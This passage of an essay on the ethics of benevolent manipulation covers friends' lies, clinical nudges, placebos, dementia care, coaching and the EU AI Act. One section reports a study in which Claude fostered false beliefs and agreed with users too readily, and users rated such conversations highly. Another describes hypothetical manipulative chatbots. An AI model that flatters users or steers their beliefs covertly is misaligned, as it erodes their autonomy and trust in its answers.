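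The senders may really have guessed wrong, so the researchers asked 223 people beforehand whether they would prefer $10 immediately or $30 in three months. Those who later got their preferred option rated their satisfaction at 5.70 out of 7, compared with 4.33 for the others. Satisfaction averaged 5.49 among those who heard the truth and 4.65 among those who heard a lie. The lie reduced satisfaction by about the same amount whether or not people got their preferred option. This counts against the idea that people will approve of being manipulated as soon as they see that the manipulator was right about them. Still, getting the preferred option mattered more than being told the truth. People who got it through a lie were, if anything, slightly more satisfied than people who got the other option through the truth.

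Explaining their good intentions didn't help liars much. In another experiment, participants could take away up to $10 from the sender's possible bonus. They took $1.97 on average from liars and $1.23 from honest senders. Some senders added a note saying they were trying to get the participant the outcome they thought that person would want. The note slightly improved participants' opinion of liars but had no effect on the amount taken.

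The researchers also asked 388 people to imagine more realistic lies. In one story, Jill recommends the salad at her favorite restaurant to a friend, although her own favorite dish is the double cheeseburger. In one version, the friend has told Jill about wanting to lose weight. Across three such stories, participants rated the liar's character at 4.54 on average if the liar knew what the other person wanted and 3.99 if not. They seem to have treated telling the liar about a wish like this as partway to giving permission to lie. Chicago Booth's *Why We Should Teach People How to Lie* describes another of the stories, in which someone falsely praises a colleague's presentation. Participants thought the praise more moral if the colleague had said she preferred comfort to candor, which is much closer to agreeing to the lie.

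The game differs greatly from the case of Irving and Tonya. The stakes were a few dollars, the sender was an anonymous stranger, and everyone found out about the lie within minutes. People might be more accepting of a friend's lie about a real danger, and their disapproval doesn't prove that a lie was wrong. But an influencer with only good intentions and a good guess can't assume that people would approve.

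A person who is grateful for having been manipulated may still become harder to help. *Prosocial Lies* reports experiments by Levine and Maurice Schweitzer in which lies that benefited people made them trust the liar's kindness more and the liar's honesty less. Tonya might count on Irving's affection but stop believing his warnings.

### Approval while the influence is still working

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations between the public and Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, which means that a conversation could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. In some conversations, Claude wrote complete messages for people to send to their partners. Severe cases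 were rare. The most common kind, involving false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average when a conversation had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and also when they had visibly come to believe something false. They did so much less often than average when they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then writing that "it wasn't me".

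The high ratings for false beliefs are unsurprising, because people who hold a false belief don't know it is false. Tonya is in the same position when she thanks Irving for the story about the gun. The low ratings were also to be expected, because the researchers identified those cases partly by looking for expressions of regret. They therefore don't necessarily show that people disapprove once they see what has happened.

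Users in this study generally asked for what they got, and Claude more often agreed with them too readily than steered them somewhere new, so it isn't a study of benevolent manipulation. Nobody knows how users would have rated a different answer, and some may have had good reasons for handing over a decision. Even so, high ratings are weak evidence that an influence is good for people if it also affects how they rate it.

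### "As judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". The economist Robert Sugden notes that they strongly insist that the judge is the person nudged, not the nudger. Sunstein compares nudges to a GPS device, which helps people get where they want to go. But drivers enter their destination, whereas a cafeteria manager who nudges her customers has to infer what they want, and different customers may want different things.

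Critics doubt that nudgers infer consent fairly. Thaler and Sunstein present nudges against smoking and overeating as helping people achieve their own ends, while libertarians reply that both habits are often rational and that the nudges impose ends people reject. Scoccia (2019), in *Paternalisms and Nudges*, finds it difficult to say whether the habits are rational, but agrees with the libertarians that Thaler and Sunstein don't take people's true preferences seriously. Suppose a man says he wants to lose weight but orders chips every day. The chips may be a weakness, or he may prefer them and talk about losing weight because people expect him to. A manager who already favors salad will believe what he says, but if he said he loved chips and always ordered salad, she would probably judge his preference by his orders instead.

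The standard also doesn't specify when people do the judging, which matters most for choices that change what they value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes experiences, such as falling in love for the first time, that teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and alter their core preferences and goals. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the standard is indeterminate for such choices, because people might be happy whichever option they chose.

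Suppose the nephew whose aunt has views about his career currently rates a life in medicine at 4 out of 10 and a life in philosophy at 6. If he practised medicine, he would come to rate it at 9 and philosophy much lower, while if he took up philosophy, he would come to rate it at 8 and medicine much lower. Whichever career his aunt steers him into, he will later judge that she made him better off.

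In his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew proposes combining the values a person has at different times, and he has since applied this idea to nudges. If the nephew's present and future values count equally, medicine averages 6.5 and philosophy 7. If his future values count three times as much, medicine averages 7.75 and philosophy 7.5, so which option scores higher depends on the weights. This method at least stops the aunt from relying on her nephew's future gratitude alone, but if she chooses the weights, he no longer judges which option is better.

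### Openness

Sissela Bok argued in *Lying* (1978) that liars should ask whether they could justify the lie to reasonable members of the public, including people in the position of those they mean to deceive. She didn't think it was enough to consult one's conscience, or friends and colleagues who may share one's bias. Thaler and Sunstein take a similar rule from John Rawls, that a government should not adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its own citizens. Rawls was concerned with principles of justice, which he thought everyone should be able to know about and accept.

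People can disclose a general policy without disclosing each act under it. Police forces announce that they use unmarked cars, but not where the cars are. Drivers can discuss the policy and object to it, even though they may mistake a particular police car for an ordinary one. Sam and Ruth have much the same arrangement.

The doctor couldn't do this. If her clinic put up a notice saying that doctors sometimes exaggerate risks for their patients' own good, patients would start to doubt every warning, including the true ones. Imagining the notice reveals a harm that she can easily miss when she thinks about one patient at a time. Irving's lie has the same problem, although many people might defend it in public. If everyone knew that friends invent stories about guns to keep women from returning to violent men, women in real danger would have a reason to doubt their friends.

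The result of the test depends largely on how influencers describe what they do. If Irving said that he helps his friends remember how dangerous their ex-partners are, nobody would object. The test is meaningful only if he also says that he makes things up, since that is what Tonya would mind.

Some philosophers also want openness about particular acts. Luc Bovens, whom Kiener quotes, thinks it should be "in principle possible for everyone who is watchful to unmask the manipulation". A watchful customer can notice that the salad is at eye level, but nobody can tell from the doctor's face that she is exaggerating.

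Anthropic included a test of this second kind in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It says, in effect, that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. The test is a warning sign, not a full definition of manipulation. It is useful because manipulators usually want to hide what they are doing, but it depends on the influencer having the right scruples. A doctor who is proud of frightening her patients into healthier habits might happily tell the whole clinic how she does it, so she would learn more by asking how a patient would feel if he found out.

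Openness isn't sufficient either, because people can exert pressure in full view. Kiener imagines Carl, a medical researcher with a grudge against a man who says that everyone should volunteer for clinical trials but has never joined one. On live television, Carl unexpectedly asks him to take part in a trial. The man recognises exactly what Carl is doing but says yes anyway. If Carl had sincerely believed that the trial would do the man good, the request would have been benevolent and completely open, but still objectionable.

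Kiener proposes that a nudge invalidates a patient's consent if, and only if, nobody could justify the nudge to that patient. This test handles Carl's case better than the openness test does, since Carl would struggle to give the man an acceptable reason for asking on television instead of by phone. It also rightly depends on what could be justified to Ruth, who has to live with Sam's tricks, and not on whether the public might approve of tricking smokers.

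### When honest persuasion has failed

Irving tried honest arguments first, which counts in his favor. Under a necessity test, manipulation is acceptable only if no honest method would achieve the same good. This rules out the doctor's lie, because she never tried telling her patient the truth. The good also has to be large enough. Otherwise, people could justify manipulating friends who refused to listen about something as minor as pasta sauce.

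A more serious problem is that honest persuasion can fail for different reasons. Tonya might accept everything Irving says and still start packing because she is lonely. Or she might hear him out, think about it for a week, and disagree. In either case, manipulation may be the only way to stop her. So if necessity were enough to justify manipulation, people could manipulate those who had carefully considered the arguments and rejected them. The failure of persuasion should count in Irving's favor only if he has evidence that something other than disagreement explains it.

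In *Justifying Clinical Nudges*, Gorin, Joffe and colleagues (2017) argue for nudging patients towards what is best for them, and their argument doesn't depend on persuasion having failed. As Søren Holm summarises it in *Authenticity, Best Interest, and Clinical Nudging*, they claim that doctors can't avoid nudging, because there is no neutral way to tell patients about their choices. They also claim that many patients have no prior preference about their treatment, and that those who do can easily resist a nudge. Holm agrees that these claims would justify many nudges if they were true, but he doubts that they are.

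The claim about resistance looks especially weak. Kiener explains that resisting a nudge can take skill, such as knowing how the influence works, as well as willpower. A patient with a firm preference has a reason to resist, but he can't resist a choice of words whose effect he doesn't notice. And a patient who has no preference between surgery and radiation may still strongly want a fair account of both.

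The claim that doctors can't avoid nudging is more persuasive. *Nudging, Bullshitting, and the Meta-Nudge* replies to Simkulet, who argues that nudging is a form of bullshitting. It argues that even if he is right, a nudged patient can still give informed consent, most obviously where the doctor can't avoid nudging. If unavoidable nudging ruled out consent, hardly any patient could consent to anything. But this excuses only the influence that a doctor can't avoid, just as a crowded subway train, in Noggle's example, excuses only the bumping that a passenger can't avoid.

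Betty's case is a better argument for nudging, because honest persuasion had failed. The more evidence her doctor gave her, the more she may have clung to her belief that she was well. The nurse's influence was hidden, Betty could hardly have resisted it, and it exploited a prejudice. Kiener nevertheless thinks Betty's consent was valid, because the nurse only got her to consider the evidence, and Betty then decided for herself. He concedes that her consent might have been invalid if she had agreed just because she thought the nurse wanted her to.

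He may be right about Betty's consent, but it isn't clear that the doctor had to arrange this in secret. She could have asked Betty whether she wanted to talk to anyone else about the results, and Betty might well have chosen the nurse.

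## Therapy and medical care

Betty's doctor had an honest option that she didn't try. Other doctors and therapists say they have no honest option, because a treatment works only if the patient doesn't understand it, or because knowing the facts would harm the patient. If they are right even once, presenting the facts plainly isn't always better. Researchers can often check such claims by seeing how patients do when someone tells them what is going on.

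### Withholding a diagnosis

The oldest medical argument for concealment is that bad news makes patients sicker. In its first code of ethics, in 1847, the American Medical Association warned doctors that their words could shorten a patient's life. When Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about 90% generally preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. Many said their preference came from clinical experience, though few had ever followed a different policy. By 1979, when Dennis Novack and colleagues put similar questions to doctors in Rochester, New York, 97% preferred to tell the patient.

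Whether this silence is manipulative depends on its purpose. A doctor who hides a fatal prognosis so that a patient will agree to more chemotherapy is steering her choice. If he hides it so as not to spoil her last summer, he deceives her but isn't steering her towards any choice.

Courts have drawn much the same line in limiting "therapeutic privilege", which lets doctors withhold facts that would harm the patient. In *Canterbury v Spence* (1972), a surgeon operated on a 19-year-old's back without mentioning an approximately 1% risk of paralysis, partly because he thought the warning might put patients off surgery they needed. The young man ended up partly paralysed. The federal appeals court in Washington held that doctors must disclose whatever a reasonable patient would consider significant. It allowed an exception where telling the patient would itself threaten his health, but rejected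 as paternalistic the idea that doctors may stay silent because the truth might lead a patient to refuse treatment.

The UK Supreme Court reached a similar position in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who was small and diabetic, faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her because she thought the risk of serious injury was very small, and that women who heard about it would ask for caesareans, which she believed were not in their interests. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. The court said that doctors may withhold information if disclosing it would seriously damage a patient's health, but not to stop a patient from making a choice they think is bad for her.

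Both courts therefore allowed doctors to withhold information to spare patients a shock, but not to steer their decisions, which is the manipulative use. The AMA's current code is even stricter. Except in emergencies, it calls withholding information without the patient's knowledge or consent ethically unacceptable.

The evidence that telling patients the truth harms them is weak. In 2008 Alexi Wright and colleagues reported on 332 people with advanced cancer, 37% of whom had discussed the end of life with a doctor. The patients who had done so were no more likely to be depressed or worried than the others, and they received less aggressive treatment in their last week of life. Doctors may have chosen the calmer patients for these conversations, so the study doesn't rule out harm to some patients.

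Doctors also have an open alternative, which the AMA recommends. They can ask patients, preferably before the test results arrive, how much they want to know and whom else they want told. A patient who would rather leave it all to her daughter can say so. Asking doesn't help with a man who is suicidal on the day his scan comes back, but his doctor usually only needs to delay telling him the results until he is safer.

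### Placebos

A placebo is a treatment, such as a sugar pill, with no active ingredient for the patient's condition. A patient who believes it is a drug may feel better because he expects to. A doctor who prescribes a placebo as if it were a drug manipulates the patient, since she gets him to take it by deceiving him.

In 2009 the philosopher Bennett Foddy defended deceiving patients by prescribing placebos. He argued that placebos are always safe, often effective and sometimes necessary. He also argued that the usual objections to deceiving patients, that it limits their autonomy and breaches their trust, don't apply when doctors prescribe placebos within proper limits. He thought patients have reason to want their doctors to be able to do this.

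Sugar pills are always safe, but doctors seldom prescribe them as placebos. When Jon Tilburt and colleagues surveyed 679 American internists and rheumatologists in 2008, about half said they regularly prescribed treatments mainly for their placebo effect. These were usually vitamins or painkillers, but 13% had recently used antibiotics, which have side effects and encourage resistance. Only 5% of those who prescribed placebos told patients plainly that they were placebos.

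Calling placebos "often effective" is also generous. In 2010, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and Peter Gøtzsche reviewed 202 trials comparing placebos with no treatment. On outcomes that patients reported on a scale, such as pain, the average benefit was 0.26 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call small. Some of that benefit may come from patients who reported an improvement out of politeness because they had been given something.

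Deception may not be necessary for a placebo to help. In 2010 Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues gave 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome either no treatment or pills that the researchers openly described as placebos. After three weeks, 59% of those taking the pills reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of those given no treatment. A 2025 meta-analysis of 60 trials of open placebos, by Johannes Fendel and colleagues, found an average benefit of 0.35 standard deviations, and 0.47 among people who were ill. The benefit was 0.39 for what participants reported about themselves but only 0.09 for objective measurements. So open placebos may change how people feel, or how they say they feel, without changing much else.

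These figures can't show that open placebos work better than deceptive ones, because the trials involved different people and conditions. Direct comparisons are more useful. Anthony Lembo and colleagues (2021) followed 262 people with irritable bowel syndrome for six weeks. On a 500-point scale, symptoms fell by about 91 points among those who knew they were taking a placebo, 100 points among those who took one in a blinded trial, and 52 points among those who took nothing. The difference between the two placebo groups could easily be chance. But people in a blinded trial know they might be taking a placebo, so this trial didn't test an outright lie. Cosima Locher and colleagues (2017) did, using a placebo cream on healthy volunteers exposed to painful heat. An open placebo given with an explanation of placebo effects reduced reported pain about as much as a deceptive one, while an open placebo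 without the explanation reduced it less.

Open placebos may also be described in a slanted way. Kaptchuk and colleagues told participants that studies had shown placebos to produce significant improvement through "mind-body self-healing processes", which was an optimistic reading of the evidence at the time. They had also recruited people by advertising a new mind-body treatment, so sceptics probably stayed away. To be completely plain, a doctor would have to say that the benefit is modest and might partly reflect how people answer questions, and hearing this could reduce the benefit.

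Someone who doubts that open placebos will work for her can agree in advance to be given one without being told when. The AMA lets doctors do this if the patient has agreed in general to try several treatments, one of which may be a placebo. This is like Ruth's arrangement with Sam about the cigarettes. In 2010 Alison Martin and Joel Katz warned some participants in a pain experiment that they would be misled about part of it, and the warning made no difference to the size of the placebo effect. So although Foddy may be right that patients have reason to want placebos, doctors can nearly always ask them first.

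### Side effects that people get by expecting them

In the nocebo effect, the reverse of the placebo effect, people suffer harm because they expect to. It is a harder problem for presenting information plainly, because the true information itself causes the harm.

In 2007 Nicola Mondaini and colleagues reported an experiment on men taking finasteride for an enlarged prostate. Of the men who knew that the drug could cause sexual problems, 44% reported them, compared with 15% of those who didn't know. Some of the informed men may have noticed or mentioned difficulties that others ignored, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

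A doctor who leaves out the warning may therefore spare some patients the side effect. It is unclear whether she is manipulating them. If she keeps quiet only to prevent the side effect, she is trying to influence their symptoms more than their choice. But some men would refuse the drug if they knew about the side effect, so her silence also influences whether they take it. And 15% of the uninformed men had problems anyway. They might have put up with these for months, or blamed their marriages, without knowing that stopping the pill might help.

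Luana Colloca and Damien Finniss suggested in 2012 that patients could agree not to be told about some side effects. The doctor might explain that some mild side effects are more common in people who have been told about them, and ask whether the patient wants to hear about these or only about the dangerous ones. The patient then knows that the doctor is withholding something and has agreed to it. The court in *Montgomery* likewise accepted that a patient may decide not to hear about risks. Asking first works for headaches and nausea, but it works badly for finasteride, because a man can't sensibly decide whether he wants to hear about sexual problems without learning that the drug can cause them, and the leaflet in the box will also tell him.

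Telling people more may be better. In the SAMSON trial, which James Howard, Frances Wood and colleagues ran in London, 60 people who had given up statins because of side effects spent four months taking a statin, four taking a placebo and four taking nothing, in one-month blocks in random order. They scored their symptoms each day from 0 to 100. The averages were 16.3 on the statin, 15.4 on the placebo and 8.0 on nothing. The pills did make them feel worse, but about 90% of the statin's effect came from taking a pill at all. The researchers then showed the participants their own results, and six months later half of them were back on statins. These patients were willing to spend a year recording symptoms, so they may have been unusually open to persuasion. Still, the trial suggests that when information harms patients, doctors can sometimes reduce the harm by telling them more.

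### Paradoxical instructions

A paradoxical instruction is one in which a therapist tells a client to do what he wants to stop doing. The psychiatrist Viktor Frankl was using the method by the 1930s. In its best-known form, an insomniac goes to bed, turns out the light and tries to stay awake. People can't fall asleep by trying, and worrying about it keeps them awake. Someone who is trying to stay awake has stopped trying to sleep, so he often falls asleep.

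Therapists can tell clients with insomnia to try to stay awake without deceiving them about why, though some have used a cover story, such as that the client needs to record his thoughts. In 1980, L. Michael Ascher and Ralph Turner gave some insomniacs the real reason for the instruction and others a cover story. Those who knew the real reason did better. A 2022 review by Markus Jansson-Fröjmark and colleagues found ten trials of the method for insomnia. The method did much better than no treatment and somewhat better than other active treatments, although most of the trials were small and old. A therapist who explains that trying to sleep keeps the client awake is persuading him rationally, because the explanation gives him a good reason to stop trying.

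In 1981, Rohrbaugh and colleagues described other paradoxical instructions, which depend on the client defying them. A therapist might tell a client who fights every suggestion that he probably isn't ready to change and should take things slowly, in the hope that he will try to prove her wrong. Rachel would likewise have rejected good career advice if Michael had sounded keen on it. If the therapist explains what she is doing, the client can no longer defy her by changing.

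There is some evidence that paradoxical instructions help. In 1989 Varda Shoham-Salomon and colleagues gave students who procrastinated either paradoxical instructions or ordinary training in self-control. The students who most disliked being told what to do gained more from the paradoxical instructions. The study was small, and results from a few sessions on essay deadlines may not apply to treating depression or violence. There is also a risk that a discouraged client will believe a therapist who tells him he isn't ready.

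Even here, the therapist could be partly open. She could tell the client at the first session that she will sometimes suggest things whose purpose she would rather explain afterwards, and let him refuse. She could also tell him that he seems to resist whatever anyone proposes, and ask what he would propose himself.

### Motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing is the usual way to ask people what they would propose themselves. The psychologist William Miller first described it in 1983 and developed it with Stephen Rollnick. It is meant for people who half want to change. If a counsellor argues that a man should drink less, the man tends to defend his drinking, and each defence strengthens his commitment to it. So the counsellor gets him to make the case for change instead.

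Suppose a client says, "I like a few drinks after work, but my wife worries about it." The counsellor can ask about the drinks or about the wife. She asks what his wife has noticed and whether any of it worries him too, and later she sums up for him what he has said against drinking. She says nothing false and the reasons are all his, but she has chosen which of them he spends the hour thinking about. Anna did much the same when she controlled which facts Bob heard about abortion.

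Motivational interviewing has a modest benefit. Brad Lundahl and colleagues pooled 119 studies in 2010 and found that it did better than weak alternatives, such as a leaflet or a waiting list, by 0.28 standard deviations. Its advantage over other specific treatments was only 0.09 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance.

A plainer method would be to discuss the reasons for and against drinking equally. Miller and Gary Rose reviewed the evidence in 2015 and concluded that this tends to weaken commitment to change in people who haven't yet decided. If so, a balanced discussion is a disadvantage when the person needs to change, but the counsellor could be wrong about whether they do.

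Miller and Rollnick discuss this problem in their textbook, including cases where the client hasn't chosen the goal. They think a counsellor may sometimes take a side. For example, she may steer a drunk driver sent to her by a court towards drinking less, even if he arrives not wanting to. But when her hopes for a client differ from his own, she should say so and negotiate. The more she stands to gain from the outcome, the less appropriate it is to selectively draw out his reasons for one side, and if she also has power over him, she shouldn't do it at all. For some decisions, such as whether to donate a kidney, they advise deliberately giving both sides equal attention.

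They also defend the method by saying that it can't create motives a person doesn't have. That is true, but it protects people less than it seems to, because someone who is torn has motives on both sides, and a skilled counsellor could probably sway him either way. Otherwise the counsellor wouldn't need to stay neutral about the kidney.

If the counsellor follows their advice, little manipulation remains. She can tell the man at the start that she thinks he would be better off drinking less, and that she will mostly ask about his own reasons for cutting down because people find their own reasons more convincing than a counsellor's. Nobody appears to have shown that telling him this makes the method less effective, and there is no obvious reason it should, since he would still hear himself say that he is worried.

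### Dementia care

In all these cases the patient can understand an explanation. Suppose a woman with advanced dementia asks when her husband, who died ten years ago, will be home. When the staff tell her he is dead, she grieves as if for the first time, forgets within the hour, and asks again. On some evenings they say he is working late.

Such lies are common. Ian James and colleagues surveyed dementia care staff in north-east England in 2006, and 96% said they sometimes lied to the people they cared for. Staff also hide medicine. Øyvind Kirkevold and Knut Engedal found in 2005 that 11% of patients in ordinary Norwegian nursing-home units, and 17% in special dementia units, had received drugs mixed into their food or drink in the previous week. Staff had recorded this in only 40% of cases.

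The paternalism objection is weaker here because it concerns competent adults. The woman can't use the truth to plan her evening or her life, and hearing it hurts her every time. But *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia* (Nordgren 2017) points out that people may be unable to make one kind of decision and quite able to make another, and that a refusal may be a reasonable response to being talked to like a small child. Nordgren's starting point is therefore to accept the refusal. Where food, washing or medicine is essential and can't wait, he thinks carers may try to overcome a refusal, after agreeing with close relatives and considering what the person wanted before the illness. He is more reluctant to do this for extras such as fall detectors and alarms.

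Nordgren lists eight methods, ranging from personalised information through rational persuasion, nudging and rewards to deception and coercion. He puts hiding crushed pills in food next to coercion, because the person neither knows nor consents. But some of his milder methods can also involve trickery. One is rephrasing the question, for example as "This is just a test, don't you want to try?" He thinks this exerts no pressure and fully respects autonomy, but if it isn't a test, it is a lie. It is better to ask a man to come outside because you need his advice on pruning the roses, provided you listen to it.

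Carers often have honest alternatives. They can respond to the feeling behind the woman's question by saying that she must miss him and asking how they met. They can also change her surroundings. Mortensen, Nåden and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging in the nursing home*, observed and interviewed staff in three Norwegian nursing-home units. The dementia unit used soft music, familiar pictures and a layout that let residents wander without being tempted by the exit. Such measures can calm residents without making them believe anything false, although a layout that conceals the exit is less innocent than music.

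It is uncertain how well these methods work compared with lying. A Cochrane review of validation therapy, in which carers respond to a person's emotions without correcting the facts, found too little evidence to say whether it helps. There is little good evidence about the lies either. The staff see the woman calm down after a lie, but she might have calmed down anyway, and if she is distrustful the next morning, they may not connect that with the lie.

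Anna Day and colleagues interviewed 14 people with milder dementia in 2011. The participants generally thought a lie could be acceptable if it was in the person's interests, and worried most about what would happen if the person realised. This suggests asking people early in the illness what they would want later. A woman who answers "Let me think he's at work" has authorised the lie, at least for as long as it comforts her.

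If nobody asked the patient, staff can still discuss a proposed lie with her family, write it down, and review it. This doesn't give her a say, but it prevents one tired person on a night shift from deciding alone that a lie is for her good. The Norwegian records suggest that staff often don't take these steps.

### Nudging patients

Nudges are much milder than lies about the dead, and doctors use them on patients who are fully competent. *“Nudge” in the clinical consultation* (Aggarwal, Davies and Sullivan, 2014) describes two hypothetical women who have had surgery for breast cancer. Eve needs chemotherapy but is afraid of it because she watched her mother suffer through treatment for lung cancer. Jennifer wants chemotherapy, which would hardly help her. Eve's doctor tells her that she has an 85% chance of avoiding serious infection and that treatment doubles her chance of being alive in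 ten years. Jennifer's doctor tells her that 15% of patients end up in hospital with an infection and that 99 out of 100 women like her gain nothing from treatment.

Aggarwal and colleagues think it is acceptable for doctors to describe the same infection risk in opposite ways, because illness and fear distort patients' reasoning and doctors have a duty to correct this. They suggest that a doctor can answer the charge of manipulation by telling the patient that the framing is meant to show why the doctor recommends the treatment.

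That is better than silence, but Eve still wouldn't know the other way of putting it. The doctors also hardly need the slant, because their arguments are so good. Eve has an 80% chance of relapse without treatment, and her mother had different drugs for a different disease. Jennifer would face real dangers for a 1% chance of benefit. Each doctor could give the infection risk both ways, explain these facts and make a recommendation.

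Soled, Cummings and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Care Physicians’ Perspectives on Nudging in Communication*, interviewed 54 intensive-care doctors in Boston. Most regarded nudging as natural and necessary, but most also had ethical worries about it, and 83% had no formal training in it. Doctors with less than ten years' experience tended to worry more about autonomy. One senior doctor said, "After 20 years, I know which treatments are best." That confidence is less reassuring because doctors are not very good at predicting what patients want. Another doctor thought that those who know what is appropriate should say so explicitly, and several said that they nudge less and recommend more openly as the stakes rise.

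Soled and colleagues used the interviews to list conditions that make a nudge easier to justify. Two of them conflict, since a nudge is said to be more justified when a bad decision would do more harm, and also when the stakes are lower. Both are attractive because a serious danger gives the doctor more reason to intervene and the patient more reason to want to make the decision himself. An open recommendation avoids the conflict because it can be as forceful as the danger requires and still leave the patient able to argue.

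Some clinicians reject nudging almost entirely. *A Qualitative Study on Nudging and Palliative Care* (De Panfilis, Peruselli and colleagues, 2021) reports a discussion with seven Italian specialists in palliative care and the psychology of cancer. One called the idea "diabolically beautiful". They feared leading patients towards the staff's idea of a good death, but admitted that nudging is hard to avoid in practice. The seven came from one hospital and were all on an ethics course, so they can't represent the profession, but their worry is specific and plausible.

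The public seems less troubled. Fridman, Hart and colleagues (2018), in *Perspectives on using decision-making nudges in physician-patient communications*, asked 89 trainee doctors and 336 members of the public about two patients with incurable cancer. In one story, the doctor could steer the patient towards hospice care by talking about what he would gain from it. In the other, she could steer the patient towards chemotherapy by describing a recent patient whose tumour had shrunk. The patients wouldn't know that this was meant to influence them. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the doctor's communication was ethical. These are the averages when the story didn't mention any mistake in the patient's thinking:

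| Who rated the doctor | Direction of the nudge | Doctor didn't nudge | Doctor nudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee doctors | Hospice | 4.50 | 6.09 |
| Trainee doctors | Chemotherapy | 4.59 | 5.23 |
| Public | Hospice | 4.96 | 5.30 |
| Public | Chemotherapy | 4.36 | 5.65 |

Both groups preferred the doctor who nudged. But the other doctor had thought of a way to influence the patient and decided not to use it, so she may have seemed to be giving up. The study didn't include a doctor who explained her reasons fully and openly, and people might have liked such a doctor best.

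Two further results are awkward for defenders of nudging. Participants were no more favorable to the nudge when told that the patient was mistaken, for example about his chance of a cure, although correcting mistakes is supposed to be the main justification for nudging. Doctors were also more favorable than the public to the nudge towards hospice, while the public was more favorable to the one towards chemotherapy. People may have approved of a nudge because they approved of the choice it promoted. If so, a doctor can't infer from general support for nudges that her patient would accept a nudge towards the option she prefers.

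### The European Union's rule on AI

Most of these practices are subject only to general medical law and professional codes, but the European Union has a specific rule against manipulation by AI systems. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that harmfully exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

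The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation contains no exception for therapy. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed one for approved therapeutic purposes, provided the patient gave specific informed consent. *Prohibitions on manipulation and persuasion EU AI Act* warned that companies might stretch such an exception by putting therapeutic claims into their terms of service. The final Act mentions treatment only in its preamble, which guides interpretation but isn't itself a rule. According to the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, the bans should not affect medical practices such as psychological treatment of a mental disease, if they follow the applicable law and medical standards, "for example explicit consent" of the patient or a legal representative.

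The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* turns that example into a requirement. A psychologist may use AI-enabled subliminal techniques in treatment if she follows the law and medical standards and has explicit consent. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the guidelines aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

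The European Commission would apply the ban to some therapeutic chatbots but not others. It would ban a well-being chatbot that exploits users' weaknesses and pushes them to exercise without rest or water until someone has a heart attack, even if the provider meant well. It would also ban one that exploits the limited intellectual capacities of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. It would not ban a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, because that chatbot isn't likely to cause significant harm. Quitting may be unpleasant, but the discomfort is temporary and the long-term benefits outweigh it.

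That example is an almost pure case of benevolent manipulation, and it doesn't mention consent. The European Commission says the ban is meant to protect autonomy as well as well-being, but the ban applies only where there is significant harm, so it doesn't protect the smoker's autonomy from the chatbot. In effect, it follows the harm account of what is wrong with manipulation. This may be sensible for a law with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, since legislators don't have to ban everything that is wrong. The chatbot might still break the rules on data protection, consumer protection or medical devices. But the fact that the ban doesn't cover it doesn't show that it treats smokers properly, and its designers could easily ask for their consent first. In its guidelines, the Commission describes a language course that uses subliminal techniques openly and with the learner's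 consent, and says that it isn't manipulative.

### Cases without an open substitute

To defend manipulating a patient, a doctor needs a case where it does good and honesty would not. The clearest is hiding essential medicine from someone with severe dementia. If a man refuses his heart tablets because he thinks the nurses are poisoning him, an explanation won't help, and he may die without them. The staff should first try another nurse, another time of day or a different form of the drug, and ask whether he still needs it. If he does and nothing else works, hiding it in his jam is probably better than holding him down. Telling a widow with dementia that her husband is at work can be justified in the same way on evenings when neither comforting nor distracting her works, though less is at stake and there is less evidence that it helps.

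The therapist who relies on a client's defiance also can't be fully open about her method. But her client is competent, there is little evidence for the method, and she can ask his permission in advance or use a different treatment. So her manipulation is much harder to justify than the nurses'. She would need a client who was in real danger and whom honest treatments had not helped, and she would also have to be confident that he would defy her.

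Researchers found that placebos can help even people who are told they are taking them, so placebos are a weaker case for deceiving patients than they once seemed. The doctor who threatened her patient with blindness can't appeal to any of these examples, because her patient could understand the truth about exercise.

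## Coaching, teaching and personal advice

Athletes hire coaches to get more out of them than they would manage alone. Suppose Leila, an amateur cyclist, hires Marco to help her ride 40 kilometres in under an hour. If Marco deceives her to help her reach that goal, he is at most a weak paternalist, because she chose the goal and he isn't replacing her judgement about what to aim for. The main remaining objection is to the deception itself, and his best answer would be that it achieves something honesty can't.

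### False feedback in sport

Sports scientists have tested deception on cyclists. In the usual experiment, a rider completes a time trial (a race against the clock) alone on a stationary bike, then repeats it against an opponent on a screen. The researchers tell the rider that the opponent is a replay of the rider's earlier performance, but they have secretly made it a little faster.

Stone, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the performance reserve*, did this with ten trained men riding 4,000 metres. Against an opponent producing 2% more power than they had produced alone, the men finished about 1% faster, in 357 seconds instead of 361. Against an opponent producing 5% more, they were not clearly faster than when riding alone. So the lie can be too big to help, perhaps because riders sense that something is wrong or stop trying to keep up.

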